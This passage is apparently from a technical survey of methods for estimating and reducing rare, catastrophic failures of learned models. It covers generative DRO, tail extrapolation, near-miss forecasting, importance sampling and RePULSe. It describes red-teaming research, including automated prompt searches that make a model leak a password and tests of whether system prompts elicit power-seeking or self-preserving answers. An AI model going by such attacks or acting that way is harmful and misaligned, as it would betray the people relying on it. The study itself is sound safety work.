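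Even with a small radius, the bound does little to keep invented inputs realistic, because reversed KL penalises a generator heavily for failing to cover real data but only lightly for adding inputs that never occur. For example, a generator that drew from the true distribution 90% of the time and produced nonsense otherwise would have a reversed KL divergence of at most −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. If GAS-DRO produces realistic examples, that is largely due to the generator's architecture and starting parameters.

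### When a generator cannot represent a failure

Wen and Yang also bound the loss that the method may miss because its generator is imperfect. They call a generator Γ-expressive if, for every distribution that might arise in testing, some choice of its parameters gives a distribution within Wasserstein distance Γ of it. They also assume that the budget ε is large enough to include such a choice for the worst of these distributions. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, the generator then adds at most L × Γ to the search's error.

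The proof combines the slope bound for Wasserstein balls with the fact that the worst generator in the set has an expected loss at least as high as that of the generator close to the worst distribution. Most of the conclusion therefore follows from the assumption that the ambiguity set contains a generator close to the distribution the developer fears. Nobody can check this assumption without already knowing what that distribution might be.

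A generator can also be very close in this sense and still omit the catastrophe. Suppose the worst distribution gives position 24 a probability of one in a million. Moving that mass back to position 4 takes 0.00002 of work, so a generator that never produced position 24 would satisfy the definition with Γ = 0.00002. The permitted error would be small if the loss at position 24 were 1,000, but with a loss of 10¹², L would be about 5 × 10¹⁰ and the permitted error about a million.

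Larger generators did somewhat better in Wen and Yang's electricity experiment. The full diffusion network had an average squared error of 0.0163, compared with 0.0171 with layers three-quarters as wide and 0.0178 with layers half as wide. A variational autoencoder had an average error of 0.0168 and a lower worst error than any of the diffusion models. These results suggest that more capacity helps with the shifts tested, but they do not measure Γ for unknown failures.

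### The electricity experiment

Wen and Yang trained a small neural network to forecast the carbon intensity of electricity (the carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour) from its recent values. The training set had 438 sequences from California in 2023 and 2024. The 14 test sets, with 312 sequences each, came from California in 2021 and 2022 and from Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom between 2021 and 2024. The table shows the average squared error across these test sets and the error on the worst one.

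| Method | Average error | Worst test set |
|---|---|---|
| GAS-DRO | 0.0163 | 0.0509 |
| DRAGEN | 0.0230 | 0.0681 |
| P-DRO | 0.0259 | 0.0820 |
| Diffusion-generated data without an adversary | 0.0271 | 0.0834 |
| KL-DRO | 0.0288 | 0.0831 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 0.0342 | 0.0879 |
| Ordinary training | 0.0450 | 0.0946 |

GAS-DRO had the lowest error on every test set. But KL-DRO, which only reweights the training examples, beat Wasserstein DRO on 12 of the 14, so allowing new inputs in the ambiguity set does not always reduce error on shifted data. Wen and Yang suggest that approximations and overly extreme adversarial examples hurt their Wasserstein baseline, so the comparison may not apply to an exact Wasserstein method.

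Fine-tuning on data from an ordinary diffusion model, without any adversary, reduced the average error from 0.0450 to 0.0271, about 62 per cent of the reduction that GAS-DRO achieved. This diffusion model was trained on only the same 438 sequences, so the benefit must have come from how it filled the gaps between them or from the additional training itself.

The test data differ from the training data in region and year, and the score is an average squared error, so the evaluation is not a good test for rare catastrophes. A forecaster with no severe failures on all 4,368 test sequences could still fail severely on up to about 0.07 per cent of such inputs (the 95 per cent upper confidence bound). Wen and Yang also chose ε = 0.015 because it gave the best average result on validation data. Like a Wasserstein radius chosen by cross-validation, this value does not reflect failures absent from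 the data.

GAS-DRO also performed well on corrupted inputs. When Wen and Yang added smooth random noise to the test sequences, its average error was 0.0171, compared with 0.0379 for KL-DRO and 0.0657 for Wasserstein DRO. Its main drawback was computation time. Training took about 32 minutes with the diffusion model and 8 minutes with the variational autoencoder, compared with two and a half minutes for KL-DRO.

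### Tests on images, computing demand and flows

*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2025) describes an earlier version of the method that uses only diffusion models and explicitly computes the constraint on the finite sample. Its results on the electricity data are identical to those in the 2026 paper, including the average error of 0.0163, so they do not independently confirm the later results.

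In the 2026 paper, Wen and Yang also trained a very small classifier on 4,096 MNIST images of handwritten digits, then tested it on MNIST and on digits collected by the US Postal Service, both with and without added corruption. GAS-DRO had an average accuracy of 71.5 per cent, compared with 68.3 for DRAGEN, 67.1 for Wasserstein DRO, 65.3 for KL-DRO and 62.0 for ordinary training. Wasserstein DRO beat KL-DRO this time, so which of the two is more accurate depends on the task. On uncorrupted MNIST images, GAS-DRO was slightly less accurate than ordinary training.

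In *3D-Learning*, Wen, Fan and Yang (2026) apply a diffusion ambiguity set to forecasting demand for language models in a data centre. An operator uses each forecast to decide how much computing capacity to provide. The training loss depends on the quality of that decision, because underestimating demand can degrade the service while overestimating it may only waste energy. They trained the forecasting model on 751 sequences of conversational use from 2023 and tested it on seven datasets, most of which included coding requests or traffic from 2024.

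The measure is regret, the fraction of the best achievable value that the operator loses through imperfect forecasts. Average regret was 0.1635 for the diffusion method, 0.2612 for KL-DRO, 0.3345 for Wasserstein DRO and 0.3625 for training without DRO. Randomly masking parts of the training data, a simpler method, gave 0.2765. As in the electricity experiment, the new conditions affected whole datasets. The results support using generated data for broad changes in demand, but the experiment did not include a rare and extreme failure.

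Flow-based methods keep the Wasserstein ball but look for a continuous worst distribution. The standard solution moves each training example to one or two new places, whereas a flow learns a smooth, invertible map that can also move inputs outside the sample. In *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) build such a map from a series of small steps and can then draw as many examples from the worst distribution as they want. They tested the method on adversarial learning, on deciding which of two uncertain distributions produced some data, and on altering data to protect privacy, and they report strong results on high-dimensional real data.

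Zhu and Xie also aim to generate examples from a continuous worst-case distribution in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Iterative Algorithms in Continuous Probability Spaces* (2024). They contrast this with methods that rely on dual formulas or shift the original data points. A continuous distribution can cover the gaps between these points more evenly. It does not by itself increase the ball's radius, and a flow trained by gradient steps may still miss a distant peak in the loss.

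### Where the new information comes from

If developers fit a generator only to their sample, the two-worlds argument also applies to the generator. Two worlds that produce the same sample lead to the same generator and, with the same random numbers, to the same generated inputs. The generator adds only assumptions about how the sampled examples extend to new ones.

These assumptions can be useful. Suppose a driving dataset contains rain by day and dry roads by night, but no rain at night. A generator that represents weather and lighting separately could produce a realistic scene of rain at night. The same assumption could also produce sunshine at midnight. The sample contains neither combination, so someone has to use other knowledge to decide which one matters.

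A generator pretrained on other data can supply some of the knowledge missing from a developer's sample. A language model trained on a large collection of text has processed descriptions of accidents, fraud and software faults that the sample may not include. It could write test cases based on them, much as experts could list dangerous scenarios for a power-planning problem. But it is less likely to invent a failure unlike anything in its training data. If the model under test learned from much the same text, the two may have the same gaps.

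To measure how much pretraining data contribute, developers could remove one type of severe failure from the sample, then retrain one copy of the model on cases from a generator fitted to that sample and another on cases from a pretrained generator. To test whether a pretrained generator can produce that type of failure without reproducing examples from its pretraining data, they would also need one whose pretraining data excluded it. The electricity and data-centre experiments do not separate these effects, because their generators learned only from the training sequences.

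A generated input is useful for training only if the correct output or the loss can also be determined. Ren and Majumdar's method does this by running the robot in a simulator. The result adds real information as long as the simulated physics is accurate. In Wen and colleagues' data-centre method, the diffusion model generates both the past demand and the future demand that the forecaster should predict. If the generated future could not follow from the generated past, the forecaster learns to make the same mistake.

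For language models, the judge is often another model, and it must be very accurate when failures are rare. Suppose one response in a million is catastrophic, and the judge detects all of these but also wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand. Only about one flagged response in a thousand is then a real catastrophe. An adversarial search may make this worse, because it favours responses with a high loss, including harmless ones that the judge wrongly flags. If the judge doesn't recognise a new kind of harm, responses with that harm get a low loss even when the generator produces them.

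An accurate judge can measure how bad the outcome is on an invented input, but not how often that input will occur. In the toy case, running the model at position 24 gives a loss of 1,000 whether the position has a probability of 0.01 or never occurs. How often an adversarial generator produces the input doesn't show how common it is either, because the search makes high-loss inputs more likely. If removing the failure makes the model worse on ordinary inputs, developers need other evidence of how common the failure is to decide whether to remove it.

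## Can failures be anticipated from near misses or by oversampling?

Developers can also look for evidence about unseen failures without enlarging the ambiguity set. They can extrapolate from the highest losses or risk scores in the sample to more extreme ones, assuming that rare failures follow the same pattern. Or they can draw inputs or responses from a distribution in which failures are more common, then correct for the change in distribution.

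### Extrapolating the highest losses

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. One of its central results, the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, concerns the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold u. For nearly all common continuous distributions, the distribution of these excesses approaches a generalised Pareto distribution as u rises. The probability that an excess is larger than y is then about

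(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ describes the tail. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and extreme losses are relatively common. If ξ is zero, the probability falls exponentially, and if ξ is negative, the losses have a maximum.

The peaks-over-threshold method fits ξ and σ to the excesses in the sample, then uses the fitted curve beyond the highest observed loss. Troop, Godin and Yu (2021), in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, give the resulting formula. With α as the tail fraction and s as the probability of exceeding u divided by α, it is

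CVaR at level α ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) × (1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ).

The threshold must not exceed the value-at-risk, so that s is at least 1. The formula also requires ξ to be below 1, because otherwise the true CVaR is infinite.

In the earlier model, whose loss exceeds x with probability x⁻², the true CVaR at α = 10⁻⁶ is 2,000, but the highest loss in a sample of 1,000 averages only about 56. For a threshold of 10, the exact parameters are ξ = 0.5 and σ = 5, and s is 0.01/10⁻⁶ = 10,000. The formula gives 10 + 10 × (1 + 99/0.5) = 2,000, the correct value.

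In practice, one would have to estimate the parameters from the roughly ten losses above 10. With an estimate of 0.3 for ξ, the formula would give about 370, and with 0.7 it would give about 15,000. Ten excesses are too few to tell these values of ξ apart reliably. A lower threshold provides more excesses, but the generalised Pareto curve may fit them less well. Troop and colleagues estimate the resulting bias and subtract it, which lets them use a lower threshold. In earlier work on choosing among options with unknown costs, they instead picked the threshold automatically, using a series of tests of how well the curve fits. These tests can check the fit only among losses that occurred. The method improved on the usual CVaR estimate for some distributions but not all.

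### Minimising an extrapolated CVaR

Deo and Murthy (2020), in *Optimizing Tail Risks Using an Importance Sampling Based Extrapolation for Heavy-Tailed Objectives*, use a similar extrapolation to choose decisions. They estimate CVaR at a moderate tail level α₀, where data are more plentiful, and scale it up:

CVaR at level α ≈ (α₀/α)^ξ × CVaR at level α₀.

In the example, CVaR at α₀ = 0.01 is 20 and the factor for α = 10⁻⁶ is 10,000^0.5 = 100, so their product is again 2,000. ξ is estimated with the Hill estimator, which averages ln(loss/threshold) over the losses in the worst fraction α₀.

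Their algorithm multiplies the gradient of CVaR by the same factor. The factor is positive, so each training step moves the parameters in the same direction as ordinary CVaR training at α₀. The extrapolation makes the steps more accurate because they use more examples, but those examples all come from the training sample.

This works under Deo and Murthy's assumptions that the loss depends on a weighted sum of heavy-tailed quantities, such as the losses on individual shares, and that all the weights are positive. Every permitted decision then has the same ξ, so decisions with a low CVaR at α₀ also tend to have a low CVaR at α. But two neural networks may have quite different tails. At α = 0.01, the model in the example has a CVaR of 20, while the earlier alternative, with a loss of 50 on one input in a hundred, has a CVaR of 50. Choosing the model with the lower CVaR at α₀ = 0.01 would therefore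 mean choosing the one that is far worse in the extreme tail.

Deo and Murthy tested the method on simulated portfolios of twelve shares. With 400 days of data and α = 0.005, the CVaR of the chosen portfolio was about 17 per cent above the lowest achievable, while the ordinary method needed more than 1,600 days to do as well. On 300-day windows of real share prices, extrapolating from α₀ = 0.1 to α = 0.01 reduced the variance of the CVaR estimate from 303 to 162.

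In these portfolio tests, αn was never below 2. The proof that the estimates become accurate assumes that α₀/α stays bounded while α₀n grows without limit, so αn must grow too. So neither the tests nor the proof covers tail levels below 1/n, where CVaR on the sample equals the maximum loss. One can still use the formula there, but its accuracy depends on the assumed tail.

### Forecasting from near misses

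The Hill estimator cannot be used when every loss in the sample is zero. But the model may have come close to failing on some of those inputs. A risk score is a continuous measure of how close it came, and a near miss is an input with a high risk score on which the model did not fail.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, score each query by the probability p that the model's response shows a given harmful behaviour. Queries with p = 0.001 and p = 10⁻⁹ would both probably get harmless responses in a single test, but their scores differ. They transform each score to −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory suggests that, for the highest scores, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a transformed score decreases roughly linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

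Suppose that one query in 100 has a p above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has a p above 10⁻⁴. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then halves the exponent of the highest p, so extrapolating the line gives a highest p of about 10⁻² among 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ among 100,000.

The main experiments covered instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for as many as 90,000 (500,000 for aggregate risk). They compared their method, which uses only the highest transformed scores, with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all of them. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude.

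| Forecast | Line through the top ten scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among the deployment queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Fraction of queries with p above a threshold, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Probability of at least one harmful response, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Of the forecasts of the highest p, 72 per cent were within a factor of ten of the true value. If the average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The method underestimated the highest p in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the baseline.

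Jones and colleagues also tested whether system prompts (standing instructions that set a model's role) would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. When no system prompt in the evaluation set had raised the probability of such an answer above 0.5, their forecast of the highest probability in deployment was wrong by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the baseline.

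In all these experiments, the evaluation and deployment queries came from the same distribution, and the deployment was at most about a thousand times larger than the evaluation set. The developers also had to name the behaviour in advance to score it. A model might be about to cause a kind of harm that nobody thought to measure, and its risk scores for other behaviours may not show it.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts from a related method. If a fraction F of queries have a harm probability below some threshold, at least one of n new queries exceeds it with probability 1 − Fⁿ. The experiment estimated F from 30 per cent of 7,725 queries, made up of 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each, and checked the forecasts on the rest. If the split was random, almost every original query had paraphrases in both portions, so the test provides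 little evidence about new kinds of query.

### Three sources of forecast error

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, study how such forecasts go wrong. They split the difference between the forecast and the highest deployment score into

noise + curvature − missing kinds,

plus a remainder that is small for some tails but not for others.

The noise term arises because the highest scores vary from one evaluation set to another. Its distribution differs between models only in scale. With Jones and colleagues' method, it also tends to make the forecast too high. A score has depth y if only one input in eʸ scores higher. The highest of 1,000 scores has an average depth of about 7.49, but the standard method assigns it a depth of ln 1,001, about 6.91. The line therefore treats the highest scores as more common than they are. This may be why Jones and colleagues'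 forecasts were more often too high than too low.

The curvature term depends on the shape of the model's tail. The forecast is too low if scores rise faster with depth than the line does, and too high if they level off.

The last term appears when deployment includes a rare, high-risk kind of input that the evaluation set lacks. Suppose that a fraction e⁻ˣ of ordinary inputs score above x. A line fitted to 1,000 of them would forecast a highest score of about 13.8 in a million uses. Suppose also that one input in 100,000 is of a separate kind that always scores 50. An evaluation set of 1,000 has a 99 per cent chance of containing none of these, but a million uses would include about ten. The forecast would be too low by about 36, and fitting a better curve to the same 1,000 scores could not correct it, because the ordinary scores contain no information about the other kind.

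Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the forecast on real prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They used prompts marked as toxic and scored each one by the probability that the model's response began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, although the deployment set of 2,050 prompts was only about eight times the size of the evaluation set.

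### Small distances and large differences in the tail

The forecast can also fail if the evaluation and deployment distributions differ even slightly. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can have a very small KL divergence and Wasserstein distance while their extreme scores differ by any amount, if the deployment is large enough.

For example, suppose scores exceed x with probability e⁻ˣ under one distribution. A second distribution is the same, except that a randomly chosen millionth of the probability mass has its scores raised by 100. The Wasserstein distance between them is 100 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.0001, and the KL divergence is at most 0.0001 in either direction. One input in a billion scores above 20.7 under the first distribution and above about 106.9 under the second. Raising a ten-millionth of the mass by 1,000 instead keeps the Wasserstein distance at 0.0001 and the KL divergence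 at most 0.0001, but widens the gap between the two one-in-a-billion scores to about 984.

The average score changes by only 0.0001 in both cases. A small KL or Wasserstein ball can therefore accurately bound the average score, yet contain distributions whose highest deployment scores are completely different.

### Training a model so that the forecast holds

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split training inputs at random into a small fit set and a large simulated deployment set. They fit a line to the highest scores in the fit set and train the model to reduce the squared error between that line and the highest scores in the deployment set.

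A model could improve the forecast by becoming more dangerous, for example by raising the scores in the fit set to match a high score in deployment. In one trial without protection against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of the harmful behaviour rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore uses the gradient of each score only when following it would lower that score, and adds a penalty that helps preserve the model's ordinary behaviour.

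They tested this in two main settings. In a password game, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters had to keep a password secret. About 0.3 per cent of the prompts came from an automated search for prompts that make the model reveal the password, so most fit sets of 44 prompts contained none of these, while most deployment sets of 891 contained at least one. In the other, an agent moved through a grid towards a goal, and only 0.15 per cent of the grids contained traps. The table shows the factor by which each method reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords and grids. Calibration means adjusting the forecast with a formula fitted to the training data.

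| Method | Password game | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Training for an accurate forecast | about 60 | 14 |
| The same, with calibration | about 75 | 52 |
| Training to lower the risk scores directly | below 6 | 15 |
| The same, with calibration | below 6 | 26 |
| Calibration alone | below 6 | 6 |

In the grid, training for an accurate forecast did about as well as direct training until calibration was added. It also reduced the agent's worst shortfall on new grids by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6 for direct training. In the password game, both kinds of training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude.

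The scores in the password game cover only the first token (a word or part of a word) of a reply, so training might have moved the leaks to later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this in a version of the game with stricter instructions and a larger model. In 8,064 longer replies, the original model leaked the password 388 times and the trained model never did.

On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler form of training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. Earlier attempts with the main method made the models' replies collapse, because the penalty meant to preserve ordinary behaviour applied at the wrong point in the response.

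The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. The training data included the rare kinds of input. Most fit sets lacked these inputs, but the simulated deployment sets usually contained them, so the training loss depended on how the model handled them. The tests then used new examples of the same kinds. If a kind of input appears in none of the training sets, its scores do not enter the loss, just as unseen inputs do not enter a reweighted objective. A harder test would leave one kind of attack out of training and include it only in the final deployment set.

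### Drawing rare failures more often

Importance sampling estimates a quantity under one distribution using draws from another. If p(x) is the true probability of an input and q(x) is its probability under the new distribution, then

E_p[ℓ(x)] = E_q[ℓ(x) × p(x)/q(x)].

The ratio p/q reduces the weight of inputs that q makes more common.

Suppose position 24 in the toy case has a true probability of 0.001 and a loss of 1,000, so it contributes 1 to the expected loss. About 90 per cent of ordinary samples of 100 inputs would not include it. If q raises its probability to 0.1, a sample of 100 will include it about ten times, and each occurrence gets a weight of 0.001/0.1 = 0.01. The estimated contribution is then (10 × 0.01 × 1,000)/100 = 1, the correct value. Ordinary sampling would need about 11,000 draws to estimate it as accurately.

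In their tutorial, Deo and Murthy use the same weights in the threshold formula for CVaR:

t + (1/(αn)) Σᵢ max(ℓᵢ − t, 0) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

In an ordinary sample of 100, each input represents a hundredth of the probability mass. In the example, each occurrence of position 24 represents only a ten-thousandth, so the sample can contain several inputs from the worst thousandth of the distribution, and CVaR at α = 0.001 no longer depends on a single input.

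The difficulty is choosing q. Deo and Murthy describe a method that looks for the most likely input that pushes the loss over the threshold in each dangerous region, then centres part of q on each of these inputs. This requires detailed knowledge of the loss function and the distribution of inputs. The dangerous regions can also move as training changes the model, so q has to change too. In principle, q only needs to give some probability to every input that could occur, but if it gives a failure a probability of 10⁻¹², a practical sample will miss that failure and the estimate will leave it out.

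The ratio p/q can also be hard to calculate. For example, nobody knows the exact probability that a chatbot user will type a particular prompt. The probability of a response to a given prompt is easier to calculate, because the model computes it.

### Estimating rare outputs of small language models

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between estimating how often rare outputs occur and exploring what those outputs are like. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several methods for estimating how often a language model would choose a particular token as its next output, in a setting where they could check the answer. They used models with one, two and four layers and generated artificial inputs by drawing each token independently, so they knew the probability of every input.

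The target tokens had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Wu and Hilton estimated the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, but allowed each estimator only 65,536 runs. Even in 4.3 billion runs, a token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times, so the reference values for the rarest tokens are uncertain.

Two of the estimators used importance sampling, with a search that favoured inputs likely to produce the target token. Two others extrapolated from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. One of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. QLD thus turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it assumes that the two parts are independent.

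Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling generally did best. However, several methods often estimated a probability of zero, which the scoring rule could not handle. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that developers would not have those true probabilities in practice. They propose a scoring rule that allows zeros and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

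Parulekar and Liu report that importance sampling often finds no input that produces the rarest targets, and so estimates their probability as zero. Their method divides a rare event into more common steps. At each step, it keeps the activations that pass a threshold and makes random variations of them for the next step. For example, if one in ten of the remaining activations passes each of nine successive thresholds, one in a billion passes them all. When the scoring rule treated underestimates and overestimates about equally, this method beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When the rule penalized underestimates much more heavily, QLD could do better because it tends to overestimate.

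Methods based on activations can give a positive estimate of a failure's probability without finding any input that causes it, but they depend on an assumed distribution of activations. The new method samples from a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, so an error in its tail carries over to the estimate. Some sampled activations may also correspond to no real input. The method is again a form of tail extrapolation, and it could miss a hidden trigger that leaves no trace in the sampled activations.

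### Training on oversampled bad responses

Importance sampling can also supply training examples. This could help when a language model is fine-tuned on its own responses, because training makes bad responses rarer and so leaves fewer of them to learn from.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address this with a method they call RePULSe. It trains a second language model, the proposal, to write low-reward responses to each prompt. The proposal aims at a distribution in which the probability of a response is proportional to

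p(response) × exp(−β × reward),

where p is its probability under the main model and β sets how strongly the distribution favours low rewards. Suppose ordinary responses have a reward of 5 and a harmful one has a reward of −7 and a probability of one in a million. With β = 1, the harmful response has a target probability of about 14 per cent.

The proposal only approximates the target distribution, so the method draws several responses from the proposal and weights each by the ratio of its target probability to its probability under the proposal. The method then lowers the main model's probability of the bad responses, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues to raise the average reward. Zhao and colleagues want the proposal to find many different kinds of bad response, so they train it with a form of KL divergence that penalises missing parts of the target distribution.

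The first test of RePULSe used a single prompt and responses of at most two tokens, so that the total probability of a list of offensive words could be calculated. Standard methods quickly reduced this probability and then made little further progress. RePULSe continued to reduce it, reaching a much lower level with almost the same average reward.

They then trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts. On new prompts, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average reward and the frequency of very low-reward responses, particularly when that frequency was low. It also appeared to make the models harder to attack with prompts designed to cause harmful responses, although this test used only ten prompts. Each method drew the same number of responses, so RePULSe updated the main model half as often as the standard methods. In other settings, where the models were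 still improving when training ended, the extra updates gave the standard methods an advantage.

The paper is motivated by the serious risk that even a one-in-a-million failure poses over billions of uses, but its evaluation could not measure failures that rare. Each training run of the smaller model was tested on 50,000 responses. If these are treated as independent, a run with no bad responses could still plausibly have a failure rate of up to about one in 17,000. For the larger model, with 10,000 responses, the limit is about one in 3,300.

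The proposal can also miss a bad response. If the harmful response in the example had a probability of one in a trillion, its target probability would be only about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, and samples from the proposal would probably never include it. Zhao and colleagues expect this problem to be greater for well-trained models, which produce few bad responses for the proposal to learn from. Their method searches for bad responses to given prompts, not for new prompts, and relies on a reward model to identify harm.

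Deliberate oversampling can itself be dangerous, because a proposal trained to write harmful responses could do damage if someone stole or released it. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that causing many severe failures during an evaluation may be dangerous, which is one reason they prefer extrapolation.

### Failures that the search does not find

Developers can search for dangerous inputs as well as dangerous responses. An automated search changes inputs to raise a model's loss or risk score, and adversarial training, in the broad sense, adds the inputs it finds to the training data. Wu and Hilton explain that training a model to reduce an importance-sampling estimate of a failure's probability is essentially adversarial training. If the search finds no example of the failure, the estimate is zero and training has nothing to reduce.

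Adding the inputs that a search finds enlarges the training sample, but CVaR and the KL and chi-square objectives can still only reweight the examples in it. Importance weights also only change how much each input counts, so the loss on any input outside the enlarged sample still has no effect on the objective.

In the toy case, suppose a search finds position 24, where the loss is 1,000, but not position 50, where it is 5,000. CVaR at α = 1/6 on the six inputs is now 1,000 instead of 10, so minimizing it now requires reducing the loss at position 24. The objective would be the same whether the loss at position 50 were zero or a billion. Reducing the loss at position 24 may also reduce it at position 50, but only if the two failures share a cause.

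A search provides information that the original sample lacks, because it runs the model on new inputs. It can therefore distinguish two worlds that produce the same training sample, if it reaches an input on which they differ. Jones and colleagues note that a search may miss such an input because it covers the wrong kind of attack or stops at an input that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst overall. It may also find failures too rare to occur in practice. Wu and Hilton add that training against one search method generally gives weak protection against others.

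If the search draws random inputs from a fixed distribution q, finding no failures can still give a useful bound on the failure rate. Suppose every input on which the model fails is at least 100 times as likely under q as in deployment. If a model fixed beforehand has no failures on a million independent draws from q, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in a million under q, and so below about 3 in 100 million in deployment. Testing on inputs drawn from deployment would need about 100 million inputs to give the same bound. But the factor of 100 has to hold for every possible failure, including kinds nobody thought of when choosing q.
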